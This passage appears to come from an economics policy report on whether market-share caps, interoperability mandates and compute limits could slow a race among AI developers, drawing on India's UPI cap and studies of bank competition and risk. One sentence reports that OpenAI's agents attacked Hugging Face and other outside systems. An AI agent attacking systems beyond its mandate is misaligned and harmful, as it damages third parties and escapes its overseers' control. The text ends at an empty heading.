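US caps on bank size are much easier to enforce. Under the Riegle-Neal Act of 1994, a bank generally may not buy a bank in another state if the combined company would hold more than 10 per cent of the country's deposits. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 sets a similar limit for mergers between financial companies, based on their share of the industry's liabilities. Regulators enforce these limits by refusing mergers, so no bank has to turn away customers.

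But a bank can pass 10 per cent by attracting more deposits. JPMorgan Chase had already done so by 2023, when regulators let it buy First Republic under an exception for failing banks. The American limits would not have restrained PhonePe or Google Pay if the two apps had grown by signing up customers. The exception also shows that even a merger limit can be set aside in a crisis, when a large firm may be the only buyer able to act quickly.

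A cap on cable companies' market share failed in court. In 1992, Congress told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to limit the share of subscribers that one cable company could serve, and the FCC chose 30 per cent. It reasoned that a new channel needed access to about 40 per cent of the market to survive. If two companies with 30 per cent each refused to carry the channel, it could still reach the remaining 40 per cent.

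A federal appeals court rejected the FCC's 30 per cent limit in 2001 because the FCC had no evidence that two companies would collude. If only one company refused to carry a channel, the FCC's reasoning would support a limit of 60 per cent. The FCC chose 30 per cent again in 2007, but the court struck it down two years later because the FCC had not properly accounted for competition from satellite television. An American cap on AI developers could face similar questions about why it was set at 30 per cent rather than 40, and whether regulators had counted all the developers' competitors.

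### The cost of enforcing a cap late

A ban on sign-ups turns away more people when the capped apps hold more of the market. If new UPI users chose apps in the same proportions as existing payments, enforcing the cap in October 2026 would have sent 77 out of every 100 to an app other than the one they wanted, compared with 85 in October 2024. For both leaders to comply, the combined share of all other apps would have to rise from 23 to at least 40 per cent. At October 2026 volumes, that means handling at least 10.2 billion payments a month instead of 5.9 billion.

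The people turned away would probably be poorer than existing users, who would keep the popular apps. Copestake and colleagues find that UPI use is highest in richer, younger, better-educated and urban areas, so people who have yet to join are more likely to be poor, old or rural. Turning them away would conflict with UPI's aim of reaching everyone, which helps explain why NPCI has been reluctant to act.

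Some of the companies that would benefit from the cap are large. Amazon and Meta were among the companies preparing to complain to NPCI about the two leading apps' dominance, according to Developments Today's *India’s instant-payments boom is running into a competition problem*. Paytm, then the third-largest app, welcomed the cap in 2021, as The News Minute's *NPCI issues guidelines for capping market share of UPI apps at 30%* reports.

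PhonePe argues that the cap is unnecessary. Its chief executive, Sameer Nigam, told a conference in October 2026 that 600 million people had yet to join UPI and that nothing stopped a rival from signing them up. Rahul Chari, a co-founder and the chief technology officer, called systemic risk "a solved engineering problem" because customers can use any other app instead. Customers can switch immediately only if they already have a second app set up. PhonePe also handles about 370 million payments a day, and if it failed and all of them moved to other apps, those apps' traffic would rise by about 82 per cent. NPCI could reduce this risk without a cap by encouraging people to keep a second app ready and by testing whether the other apps could handle the extra traffic.

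A cap that AI developers expected to escape would do little to slow their race. After two postponements of India's cap, PhonePe has little reason to give up customers before the deadline. A regulator could make a cap more credible by adopting it before any firm exceeded the limit, when nobody would have to be turned away, and by making the ban on sign-ups automatic. But firms that the cap later restrained would still have millions of satisfied customers to support their request for an extension.

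## Which parts of the AI market these policies could reach

A payment of 20 rupees is worth the same whichever app sends it, so moving a customer from PhonePe to a smaller app does her little harm. AI models differ in quality, so a programmer who has to give up the best coding model gets worse code, at least until another company's model overtakes it. NPCI can also count every payment, because they all pass through one shared system. Nobody can count every use of an AI model, because companies buy access from dozens of sellers and anyone with enough hardware can run an open-weight model in private.

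Market shares in AI also move much faster. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) examines OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can send requests to hundreds of models through one interface. Anthropic's models peaked at half of all usage there in early 2025. By the middle of the year Google had just over 40 per cent, and xAI also held first place for a time. None of the ten most used models in December had existed in February. PhonePe's share of Indian payments, by contrast, fell by less than three percentage points in two years.

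India measures market shares over three months. In AI, a developer could attract customers with a new model, reach the limit and have to stop accepting new customers just as a rival's better model began to draw its existing ones away. The cap would then restrict a company that was already losing its lead. A longer averaging period would avoid this, but would also give a developer with a lasting advantage more time to pull ahead before the cap applied.

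### Business customers who can already leave

Customers of OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, already have most of what a mandate for common interfaces would give them. OpenRouter charges 5.5 per cent on the credits they buy, so a start-up that buys $10,000 of credits a month pays $550 to be able to switch models easily. Fradkin (2025) found that apps on OpenRouter commonly use several models at once.

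Customers move between developers less than one might expect. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of the previous version fell by nearly as much as use of the new one rose, while rivals' leading models lost hardly any traffic. Claude 4 Sonnet also took most of its early usage from its predecessor. When use of Grok Code Fast 1, a low-priced coding model from xAI, grew, use of other models did not immediately fall. The whole market was expanding so quickly that a developer's share could shrink even if it kept its customers.

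These buyers do not respond much to price either. Open-weight models cost about 90 per cent less than closed ones with similar test scores, but their share of usage fell from 45 per cent in August 2025 to 25 per cent in December. *State of AI* (2026), another study of OpenRouter, finds that a 10 per cent lower price is associated with only 0.5 to 0.7 per cent more usage. This probably understates how much buyers care about price, because better models tend to cost more. Demirer and colleagues get a cleaner estimate by comparing companies that sell the same open model. A seller that cuts its price by 10 per cent gains about 11 per cent in usage, which is still a weak response for an identical product.

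These customers all use the same interface, so it cannot be what keeps them with one company. They may stay for quality, speed or reliability, or because they have spent months writing instructions that suit one company's models. A mandate would not change quality, speed or reliability, and it would make those instructions easier to reuse with another company's models only if developers made their models respond to instructions in the same way.

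OpenRouter attracts young companies that want to be able to switch models. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) notes that its data leave out large companies with negotiated contracts, which probably migrate more slowly because they have tested and approved their systems around a particular model. A bank that uses AI to review loan documents, for example, might have checked the model against thousands of past cases and got approval from its lawyers. It would have to repeat all of that for a new model, even one that accepts the same commands.

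There is some evidence that larger firms use more than one model, but it is of little help in judging whether they would change developer. Demirer and colleagues also had data from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, where the share of firms using only one model in a month fell from over 75 per cent in mid-2023 to slightly more than half in mid-2025. Most of the firms that used several still relied on one for over 90 per cent of their usage, which suggests that they were trying out the others. OpenAI's models were also the only ones widely used on Azure in those years, so a firm that used two models was usually comparing two OpenAI products. *Contested Ground* (2025), a consultancy paper, is more optimistic, finding that business customers deliberately deal with several providers, probably because earlier technologies locked them in.

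Suppose retesting costs the bank $200,000 and a rival's model would save it $10,000 a month. The bank would need 20 months to recover the cost, by which time both models will be obsolete. Now suppose the bank could take its test cases, its records of past answers and the examples it used to adapt the old model, and that this halved the cost of retesting. It would then need ten months, which is still a long time in this market. A portability mandate would therefore help such customers most if it covered everything they need to test a replacement and stopped developers from withdrawing old models at short notice.

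### Chat histories and shared protocols

The consumer market is more concentrated than the business market, and Frazier puts OpenAI's share of it at about 60 per cent. Consumers may stay with a provider partly because it holds their chat histories.

Users can already move some of their data between AI services. Since 2018, EU data protection law has given people a right to receive, in machine-readable form, the personal data they provided to a company. This right generally does not cover conclusions the company has drawn about them, which may be the most useful part of an assistant's memory. ChatGPT lets users download their conversations. Anthropic lets customers bring memories into Claude by asking their old assistant to write out what it remembers and pasting the answer into Claude, though this works only as well as the old assistant's summary.

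A mandate could require a complete export in a common format, including the assistant's own notes on the customer, but it might still lead few people to switch. ChatGPT has kept most of its lead even though its users can take their conversations elsewhere, so habit and familiarity may keep them there more than stored data does. India's experience with UPI supports this explanation, since two payment apps still dominate even though switching is very easy.

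Developers have gone further in connecting their assistants to other companies' tools. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in November 2024, is a shared protocol for connecting AI systems to calendars, databases and other software. Connecting 5 assistants to 20 tools would take 100 connectors without a shared protocol, but only 25 with one, because each assistant and each tool needs just its own. OpenAI and Google adopted MCP in 2025, and Anthropic handed it to a foundation that December.

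No law made developers do this. Each developer gains when its assistant can use more tools, so its interests match its customers'. Their interests align less when a customer wants to move what the assistant remembers about them to a competitor. A regulator could leave tool connections to the industry and concentrate on letting customers export their data.

### The European rules on access

The EU has gone furthest in making access a legal duty. Its Data Act has applied to cloud services since September 2025. A customer can leave with no more than two months' notice, and the provider must normally complete the move within 30 days. From 12 January 2027, providers may not charge for switching, though a customer who ends a fixed contract early may still owe a penalty. The Act covers software that customers rent over the internet, so it probably includes most paid access to AI models. However,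 providers can withhold trade secrets, so a company that has paid to adapt a closed model could take its own data, but probably not the adapted model.

The Digital Markets Act can help AI companies that depend on the large platforms it regulates, although it does not cover generative AI as such. On 16 July 2026, the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) announced two binding decisions. From July 2027, people with Android phones will be able to wake a rival's assistant by voice, as they can now wake Google's. They will also be able to have the rival's assistant book a taxi or suggest replies in a chat app. About 60 per cent of mobile users in the EU use Android. From January 2027, Google must also share anonymised search data with competing search engines, including AI chatbots that search the web, at a price set by a formula.

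Google objected that giving outside apps such deep control of a phone would bypass its security protections, as Siddiqui (2026) reports in *Rival AI assistants could soon gain full access to Android features*. The final decision partly addresses this concern by requiring rivals to get certified before they use some of the features. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) counts twelve features that Google must open, five of which require certification, while the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* lists eleven features in total. Open banking gives the job of certification to a regulator, but here Google will judge whether its competitors are safe, even though it has the most to lose from competition.

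The rules for messaging rest on ordinary antitrust law. In October 2025, Meta announced that it would bar rival general-purpose AI assistants from the interface that businesses use to reach people on WhatsApp. In March 2026, it let them back in for a fee. The European Commission considered the fee equivalent to a ban and on 9 June ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days, according to its *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026). This was only the second time the Commission had used its current power to intervene before finishing an investigation. MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that, in the full decision, the Commission rejected Meta's arguments that rivals did not need WhatsApp and that technical strain justified keeping them out.

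The order lasts until the investigation ends or June 2029, whichever comes first. Meta said it would appeal, and complained that the Commission was giving OpenAI and other very large companies a free service that smaller European firms pay for (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). Meta has an interest in saying so, but it is probably right that the large companies benefit most. Start-ups can put assistants on WhatsApp too, but hundreds of millions of people already know OpenAI's.

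These rules open routes to customers, but none of them makes a developer share model weights or research. They will probably affect the race mainly by changing how customers are divided among the companies already in it. That can still affect those companies' incentives. Google's control of Android gives it some customers whether or not it has the best model. If rivals can compete for those customers on equal terms, Google has to win business that was previously safe.

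### Customers or automated research

Both policies would do much less to slow developers that are mainly racing to automate AI research. The winner would have AI systems that build better AI systems, and it could keep that advantage whether it had 30 per cent of the world's customers or none.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside evidence of how much AI is speeding up AI development. Over 11 weeks, METR's researchers studied data on staff and computing power and internal test results for released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports their tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts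 for about 80 per cent of the speed-up. If so, Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old pace without that help.

The estimate is uncertain because different ways of analysing the benchmarks give 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, and most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Including other developers' models lowers the figure to 1.4. But METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing over the next year. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* is consistent with this acceleration, reporting that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025.

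Some observers expect AI's acceleration of AI research to compound. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if it does, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads the findings similarly but allows that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for when AI has dramatically accelerated progress. On 10 November the company said it had met that threshold, based on what it expects from future models. A developer that believes a decisive system is a year away has little to lose if a regulator takes some of its customers in the meantime.

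Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying rivals could use it to speed up their work. A company that cared only about sales might do the same, because faster research also produces better products. So the redactions show that Anthropic values its research methods, but not whether it values them for attracting customers or for advancing further research.

Gan's formula can show how much a cap's effect depends on which parts of the market it reaches. In Gan's main scenario, three developers race for a prize Π, and the hurdle, which measures how much danger they will accept to avoid a month's delay, is 8.25 per cent a month. Suppose a cap halves only the part of the prize that consists of customers, and all developers share what the winner gives up.

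| Part of the prize that consists of customers | Hurdle with three developers | Hurdle with four developers |
|---|---|---|
| All | 4.5 | 5.8 |
| Two-thirds | 5.75 | 7.4 |
| One-third | 7.0 | 9.0 |
| None | 8.25 | 10.6 |

If the cap brings in a fourth developer, it slows the race only if customers make up at least half of the prize. If they make up less, the extra competitor adds more pressure to race than the smaller prize removes.

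Nobody has measured that fraction, and it may differ between companies. It may also be falling, because as developers get closer to automating research, they can hope for larger rewards beyond winning today's customers.

### How a cap could reach research through the budget

Developers need money to do research, even if they are not racing for money. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd describes a flywheel in which better models bring in revenue and that revenue pays for more computing power. By Todd's figures, the combined revenue of frontier companies other than Google grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. A market-share cap might slow research by reducing this revenue.

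The first effect could be the opposite, because a developer that turns customers away can use the chips that served them for research. For example, if a developer uses 60,000 chips to serve customers and 40,000 for research, a cap that takes away a third of its customers would free 20,000 chips and could increase its research capacity by half.

Its budget then shrinks. If revenue paid for half of its chips and investors for the rest, it would lose about 17,000 chips when it lost a third of its revenue. It would still have about 43,000 for research, slightly more than before. If revenue had paid for 90 per cent, it would lose 30,000 chips and have 30,000 left for research, a quarter fewer than before. Research would be unchanged if revenue had paid for 60 per cent, the share of chips that served customers. A cap slows research through this channel only if revenue pays for a larger share of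 the developer's chips than its customers use.

Investors would probably react too, because they expect large sales later and a cap would limit those sales. If they also cut their funding by a third, the developer would have about 27,000 chips for research. This effect may be strongest for companies raising money from the public. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that in November, Anthropic was preparing what could be the largest initial share sale ever. Anthropic would have had to list a legal limit on its market share among the risks it described to buyers. But some investors may be betting on automated research rather than sales, and they would have less reason to leave. Google could also pay for AI research out of its advertising profits, so a cap on AI customers would restrict its budget less than Anthropic's or OpenAI's.

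Fast growth weakens the effect further, because a capped company's sales can still grow with the market. If a market grew eightfold in a year while a developer's share fell from 45 to 30 per cent, the developer's revenue would still grow more than fivefold. At the 2024 growth rate, its revenue would roughly double. Korinek and Vipra report that the cost of training a frontier model had been growing about threefold a year, so the cap would squeeze the training budget at the 2024 growth rate but hardly at all if the market grew eightfold. A cap would therefore restrain research most in a slow-growing market, when developers may already be cutting back.

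Customers give AI developers data as well as money. Programming made up nearly half of recent usage on OpenRouter, and a model that has learned from programmers' corrections may also be more useful in its developer's own research. A market-share cap would leave the capped company with less of this data. The loss may be small, since *Contested Ground* finds that the feedback loops that helped search engines and social networks seem to be largely absent from generative AI.

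### Who would serve the customers a leader turns away

Some of those customers need the best model they can get, so they would go to the leading company's closest competitor, which would gain revenue for its next training run. People worried about racing should fear this outcome most, because it moves money from the leading company to the one most able to overtake it.

However, most usage does not need a frontier model. Demirer and colleagues compare the models people use by their test scores. In December 2025, the best available model scored above 0.7, but customers processed nine-tenths of their text with models that scored about 0.6 or less. Average scores by task ranged from 0.51 for programming to 0.32 for translation. A capped leader could keep its most demanding customers and turn away those with simple tasks, who could use many other models.

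A large part of that work could go to open-weight models, including Chinese ones. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reached 20 per cent of usage on OpenRouter at its peak in mid-2025. Most new entrants have also been developers of open models. By December 2025, OpenRouter had listed models from 75 open developers and 10 closed ones, and the number of closed developers had not changed since April.

A cap would be hard to apply to open-weight models. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it cannot turn new users away, because other companies can sell access and customers can run the model themselves. A regulator could count other companies' sales towards the developer's share, but it could not count private use. It could ban particular foreign models, but that would need a separate law and justification. Exempting open models would be simpler, but it would give Chinese developers an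 advantage over the American companies under the cap.

That advantage would bring them less money than it might seem. For some open models, more than 20 companies sell access, and the developer may receive nothing from those sales. Open models are also far cheaper. A customer who had spent $100 on a capped leader's model might spend about $10 on an open one of similar measured ability, and much of that would go to whoever owned the chips. The other $90 would no longer fund anyone's frontier training. A cap that sent customers to open models could therefore slow the race among American developers without doing much to fund a race among Chinese ones. It would still help Chinese developers win users and influence, and any money they earned would come at the leaders' expense.

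A legal cap on the leading developer's market share would give application makers more bargaining power. Many of them already send simple requests to cheap models and save the expensive ones for hard problems, so a company that makes a coding assistant could move some requests to another developer without its customers having to do anything. Those customers wouldn't see a message like the one NPCI drafted for people whom a payment app turns away, though some programmers might notice worse answers. The application makers would choose which other developer got the business, and the leader would have to offer them better terms to keep receiving the limited number of requests they send to frontier models.

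### Limiting computing power instead

A cap on computing power limits research directly, regardless of how it is funded. Developers now use AI systems to write code and run experiments. These systems need chips just as training runs do, so a company with fewer chips can run fewer automated researchers.

But a developer could choose which uses of its computing power to cut. In Gan's scenario, racing developers use 50 per cent of their computing power for capability research, 5 per cent for safety and 45 per cent for customers. If a cap took away a third of the total, a developer could maintain its research and safety work by cutting the computing power it uses for customers by nearly three-quarters. It would lose revenue and might not be able to do this for long, but a developer that expected to win the race within a year might do it anyway. A limit on computing power could hurt customers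 before it slowed research, and the law would need a separate limit on research to prevent this.

A cap on customers frees chips for research, whereas a cap on chips forces a developer to choose between research and serving customers. Applying both would limit how many chips a developer could shift to research, but the developer would still decide how to divide the chips it was allowed to keep.

METR's findings suggest another weakness. Lorica reports that METR's researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain Anthropic's acceleration. If better methods explain much of it, a developer can keep speeding up with the same number of chips, and a limit on chips that looks strict when a legislature passes it may be loose a year later. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that such a limit could make AI more dangerous in a market with few firms.

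A cap on each company's share of computing power would also leave the total unlimited. Four developers with a quarter each could all double their chips every year without breaking a 30 per cent cap. The cap would keep them evenly matched, and a race between evenly matched competitors may be the most intense kind. A fixed ceiling on the chips each developer may use for research would slow all of them, even one with no customers, but that would be a general limit on the pace of development rather than a competition policy.

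## Whether competition makes banks take more risk

A developer with strong rivals can expect smaller future profits, so it has less to lose if it causes a disaster. Economists have debated since the 1980s whether this makes firms reckless, mostly using evidence from banks. Like an AI developer, a bank keeps the gains from its risks but passes some of the losses to others. Suppose a bank's owners put in $5 million and its depositors $100 million. If risky loans bring in an extra $10 million, the owners keep it all. If the loans lose $30 million, the owners lose $5 million and the depositors, or whoever insures them, lose the other $25 million. Similarly, a developer that releases a model early keeps the revenue, while strangers may suffer most of the damage from an accident.

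### Why future profits can make a bank careful

A bank that fails loses its licence and the profits it would have made later. Economists call the value of those profits its charter value or franchise value. Liberty Street Economics' *Once Upon a Time in the Banking Sector* (2019) explains that banks in highly competitive markets have a lower charter value, so they may be more willing to take unnecessary risks.

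Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz (2000), in *Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation*, turn this into a simple test. Each year, a bank can lend carefully or gamble on loans that pay more if they succeed but less on average. The gamble succeeds with probability θ, and if it fails, the regulator closes the bank. The bank lends carefully as long as

extra profit this year from gambling ≤ (1 − θ)δ*V*.

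Here *V* is the value of lending carefully forever, and δ is what a dollar next year is worth today. The right-hand side is the chance of failure multiplied by the value of the later profits the bank would lose if it failed.

Suppose a bank has $100 million of deposits and no money of its own. Careful loans earn 8 per cent. Risky loans earn 12 per cent nine times in ten and lose 40 per cent otherwise, so they return 6.8 per cent on average. A dollar next year is worth 90 cents today. Competition forces the bank to pay its depositors more.

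| | Depositors earn 3% | Depositors earn 6% |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly profit from careful lending | $5.0m | $2.0m |
| Expected profit this year from gambling | $8.1m | $5.4m |
| Extra profit from gambling | $3.1m | $3.4m |
| Value today of later careful profits | $45m | $18m |
| Expected loss of those profits from gambling | $4.5m | $1.8m |

The gamble isn't worth it for the bank when depositors earn 3 per cent, but it is when they earn 6 per cent, and the bank switches at 4.4 per cent. The gamble is the same at both rates, and the gain from it barely changes. Competition makes the bank more willing to gamble by reducing the value of its future profits.

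### American deregulation and the limits of capital rules

US deposit insurance had let banks take risks with depositors' money for about fifty years before major problems appeared in the early 1980s. *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (Keeley, 1990) argues that the problems came late because banks were careful while their charters were valuable. Growing competition then eroded that value, so banks made riskier investments and held less capital. Keeley tested this explanation in a 1988 working paper on 85 large bank holding companies (companies that own banks) from 1970 to 1986. Hellmann and colleagues report that Keeley found that reforms that increased competition were directly related to lower charter values and more bank failures.

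This evidence fits the theory but cannot prove it. Bad loans also lower a bank's value, so risk-taking could have reduced charter values, rather than low charter values leading banks to take more risk.

Regulators usually respond to such risks with capital requirements, which make a bank's owners put more of their own money at stake. Hellmann and colleagues show that these requirements can instead lead a bank to take more risk. Extra capital exposes the owners to more of the losses, but it also lowers the bank's future profits, because shareholders expect a higher return than careful loans earn. If the bank in the example needs capital equal to 10 per cent of its deposits and shareholders want a 12 per cent return, it starts to gamble when depositors earn about 4.8 per cent instead of 4.4. If shareholders want 20 per cent, it starts to gamble at about 4.0.

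Repullo re-examined this result in a later model and was more favourable to capital rules. When every bank has to hold more capital, banks can pass the cost to depositors by paying them less, which protects their future profits. Similarly, if a safety requirement applied to every AI developer, they might be able to recover some of its cost through higher prices.

Hellmann and colleagues recommend combining capital requirements with a ceiling on the interest banks pay depositors. They also consider limiting the number of banks, which would raise each bank's future profits but leave it free to outbid the others for deposits. A bank that plans to gamble has the most reason to bid high, because it expects to earn more on each extra deposit. This is an argument for setting a common rule on how firms compete rather than relying only on limits on their number to make them careful.

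Such rules can lead firms to compete in other ways. When American regulators capped deposit rates in the 1960s and 1970s, banks competed by opening branches and giving away goods such as toasters. This was wasteful but mostly harmless. An AI developer that could not train a larger model might compete by giving its existing one more autonomy, which could be dangerous.

### Why market power can also make banks riskier

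Boyd and de Nicoló (2005), in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, described the evidence that competition makes banks riskier as "mixed" and argued that competition can make them safer. A bank with little competition can charge more for loans, and borrowers who owe more have a stronger reason to take risks.

Suppose a shop owner borrows $100,000 and doesn't have to repay it if the business fails. A safe plan brings in $115,000 for certain, while a risky one has a 60 per cent chance of bringing in $120,000 and otherwise brings in nothing. If the bank charges 5 per cent interest, the safe plan leaves the owner with $10,000 and the risky one with an average of $9,000. At 12 per cent, the safe plan leaves $3,000 and the risky one an average of $4,800. The higher rate makes the risky plan more profitable for the owner than the safe one, and so makes default more likely.

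In *Bank Risk-Taking and Competition Revisited* (2003), De Nicolo and Boyd worried that the older theory had encouraged regulators to respond to unstable banks by promoting mergers. In *Bank Competition, Risk, and Asset Allocations* (2007), Boyd, De Nicolò and Jalal presented a later model that also predicts that competition lowers the risk of bank failure. They tested it on data from about 2,500 American banks and 2,600 banks in 134 non-industrialised countries. Such comparisons cannot easily separate the effect of competition from the effect of whatever made some markets more competitive.

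In 2010, Martinez-Miera and Repullo combined the two arguments. Lower loan rates make borrowers safer, but they also reduce the interest from borrowers who repay, which the bank needs to cover its losses on those who default. Suppose a bank lends $100 million at 8 per cent, pays depositors 3 per cent and loses everything on the 4 per cent of loans that default. It earns $680,000. If competition cuts the loan rate to 6 per cent and defaults fall to 3 per cent, the bank loses $180,000 even though its loans are safer. If defaults fall to 2 per cent, it earns $880,000.

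The overall result can be a U-shape, in which the first few competitors make bank failures less likely and later ones make them more likely. *Competition and Risk Taking in Banking* presents a model in which more competition always makes failures more likely. In the model, banks with thinner margins choose safer loans because they are closer to failing, but they still fail more often.

AI developers have no obvious equivalent of the first half of the U, where more competition makes banks safer by making their borrowers safer. A customer who pays more for an AI subscription has not borrowed from the developer and has no new reason to gamble with its money. Evidence that market power makes banks riskier through their borrowers is therefore little reason to expect more competition to make AI safer.

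Competition may not always improve the quality of a bank's borrowers. Beyhaghi, Fracassi and Weitzner (2026) point out that having more banks can worsen the winner's curse, because more applicants may have been rejected by other banks. Average interest rates can then rise, and weaker borrowers can get loans.

This problem does have a counterpart in AI. If each developer independently refuses 90 per cent of the people who ask for help building a weapon, a person who asks one developer has a 10 per cent chance of getting help, and a person who asks four has a 34 per cent chance.

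### Banks exposed to competitors from other states

To tell whether competition affects risk-taking, economists need changes in competition that are unrelated to how risky a bank already is. *Does Competition Affect Bank Risk?* (Jiang, Levine and Lin, 2017) uses the end of American restrictions on interstate banking. For most of the twentieth century, states kept out banks from other states. Between 1982 and 1995, they lifted these bans at different times and for different states. California, for example, admitted banks from Arizona and five other states in 1987, from Idaho in 1988 and from Nevada in 1989.

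Banks expand more readily into nearby places, so letting Arizona banks into California put more pressure on a bank in the south of the state than on one in the north. Jiang and colleagues used distance to estimate how much new competition each of 446 bank holding companies faced from 1987 to 1995. This let them compare companies in the same state and year, which rules out explanations such as a statewide recession.

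Moving a company from the 25th to the 75th percentile of competition made its share price an estimated 62 per cent more volatile. (The paper reports about 48 per cent because it treats a rise of 0.48 in the logarithm of volatility as a percentage.) Expected losses on the worst 5 per cent of trading days rose by a similar amount. Competition also reduced profits and charter values, and pushed banks towards new customers and business other than lending, as the theory predicts.

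Jiang and colleagues found no significant link with risk when they used older measures of competition, either only the date on which a state first admitted outside banks or the concentration of its banking market. In 1998, Jayaratne and Strahan had found that state-level deregulation reduced bad loans.

However, a bank's shares can become more volatile even if its managers take no new risks, because thinner profits make any given loss larger in proportion. Berger, Öztekin and Roman (2017) found that banks responded to deregulation by aiming for more capital, which suggests that some became more cautious in at least one respect.

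Banks can also fail because depositors panic. Carletti and Leonello's *Credit Market Competition and Liquidity Crises* (Review of Finance) finds that competition can make such crises less likely. None of these studies is about open banking, and there is little direct evidence on whether open banking has made banks take more risk.

### Towns with just over 6,000 people

Carlson, Correia and Luck (2022), in *The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability*, studied actual bank failures in the late nineteenth century, when American banks had no deposit insurance, central bank or prospect of a bailout. The founders of a national bank needed $50,000 of capital in a town of up to 6,000 people, according to the latest census, and $100,000 in a larger one. When a new census put a town just above 6,000, the capital needed to start a bank there doubled, while existing banks could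 operate as before.

Towns just above and just below the limit were otherwise similar, so the researchers could compare their existing banks over the following decade. For every four or five towns above the limit, about one fewer new national bank opened. Lending by existing banks there grew by 12 to 17 percentage points less, against average growth of 27 per cent, according to Carlson and colleagues' 2020 slides. These protected banks also held more capital relative to their assets and were less likely to fail.

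The size of the effect on failure is uncertain. Carlson and colleagues' 2019 draft gives a reduction of about 5 percentage points over ten years and the slides give 6, but only 3 or 4 per cent of all the banks in the sample failed. A reduction that large is possible only if banks just below the limit failed much more often than average. The estimate in the slides also uses only 203 observations from above the limit, which would include about six failures at the average rate.

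Calef, Chzhen and colleagues (2023), in *A Comment on "The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability"*, report the published estimate as about 8 points. They reproduced nearly all of the original results and found most of them robust. But estimates in three of the re-examined tables generally lost statistical significance when they dropped the highest and lowest 1 per cent of values, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size.

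Competition also had benefits. Ten years after the census, farm output per person was about a fifth lower in places where it had become harder to start a bank.

Lending slowed as soon as the new census appeared, and it slowed about as much in towns where no new bank opened over the decade. Existing banks seem to have lent freely to deter newcomers, then cut back when newcomers became less of a threat. If the threat of new competitors affects safety in the same way, an interoperability mandate could make a leading AI developer less careful just by making it expect a new competitor, before any had reached the frontier.

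### What an AI developer has to lose

Many AI developers lose money, so they have no current profits to protect. Their value rests on the profits that investors hope they will make later, and a disaster could destroy it. But some of that value depends on winning the race, so a developer may have to take risks to get those profits, whereas a bank protects its future profits by being careful.

Suppose a developer has a business worth $100 billion, which it will keep whoever wins the race, and a one-in-three chance of winning a $40 billion prize. Rushing would raise that chance by ten percentage points but carry a 5 per cent risk of an accident that ruins the company. On average, being careful is worth $113 billion and rushing is worth $111 billion. If the prize were $100 billion, rushing would be worth more, at $136 billion against $133 billion.

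A cap that shrank the prize from $100 billion to $40 billion would therefore make this developer careful. But if a portability mandate then cut its secure business to $30 billion by making it easier for customers to leave, rushing would again be the better choice, worth $45 billion compared with $43 billion for being careful. Research on banks mainly supports protecting the secure business, while research on races supports shrinking the prize.

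A cap's effect on weaker developers depends on whether they end up with a business worth keeping. Hellmann and colleagues describe how insolvent banks "gamble on resurrection" because their owners have nothing more to lose. A cap that barely kept a failing developer in business could lead it to take similar risks, whereas a profitable share of the market could make it more careful.

Future profits restrain a company only if an accident could put them at risk. A bank that cannot repay its depositors loses its licence, but OpenAI kept its business after its agents attacked Hugging Face and other outside systems. A government could create a similar threat for AI companies by licensing frontier developers and revoking the licence of any that caused serious harm through carelessness. The threat would be less credible if many other companies relied on that developer's models.

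Bank supervisors also inspect lending and can intervene before a bank fails. Modern studies therefore measure how competition affects firms that already face supervision and capital rules. AI developers without equivalent rules might react more strongly to competition. Carlson and colleagues consider their findings especially relevant to lightly regulated parts of finance, which makes their nineteenth-century banks a better guide to AI in this respect, although even those banks reported their accounts to a federal supervisor.

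### When one firm's failure ends every firm's future

A careful bank usually survives the failure of a reckless one and may gain its customers, but a global AI catastrophe would destroy the future profits of careful developers too. Those profits are worth less to each developer because it could lose them however careful it is.

In the earlier example, the bank needs to make at least $3.6 million a year from careful lending for its future to be worth protecting. If a rival's gamble had a 10 per cent chance each year of destroying every bank, the first bank would need $6.8 million a year to stay careful. With three such rivals whose risks are independent, it would need more than $12 million. Careful loans earn only $8 million, so it would gamble even if it paid its depositors nothing.

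## How AI developers treat safety under competitive pressure

Only a handful of companies build frontier AI, and they all face much the same rivals at once, so economists can't compare them the way they compared hundreds of banks as states opened their markets one at a time. The direct evidence on whether rivalry makes AI developers less careful comes from games in which volunteers play the developers, and from what the real developers promised and did in 2026.

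### A race between volunteers

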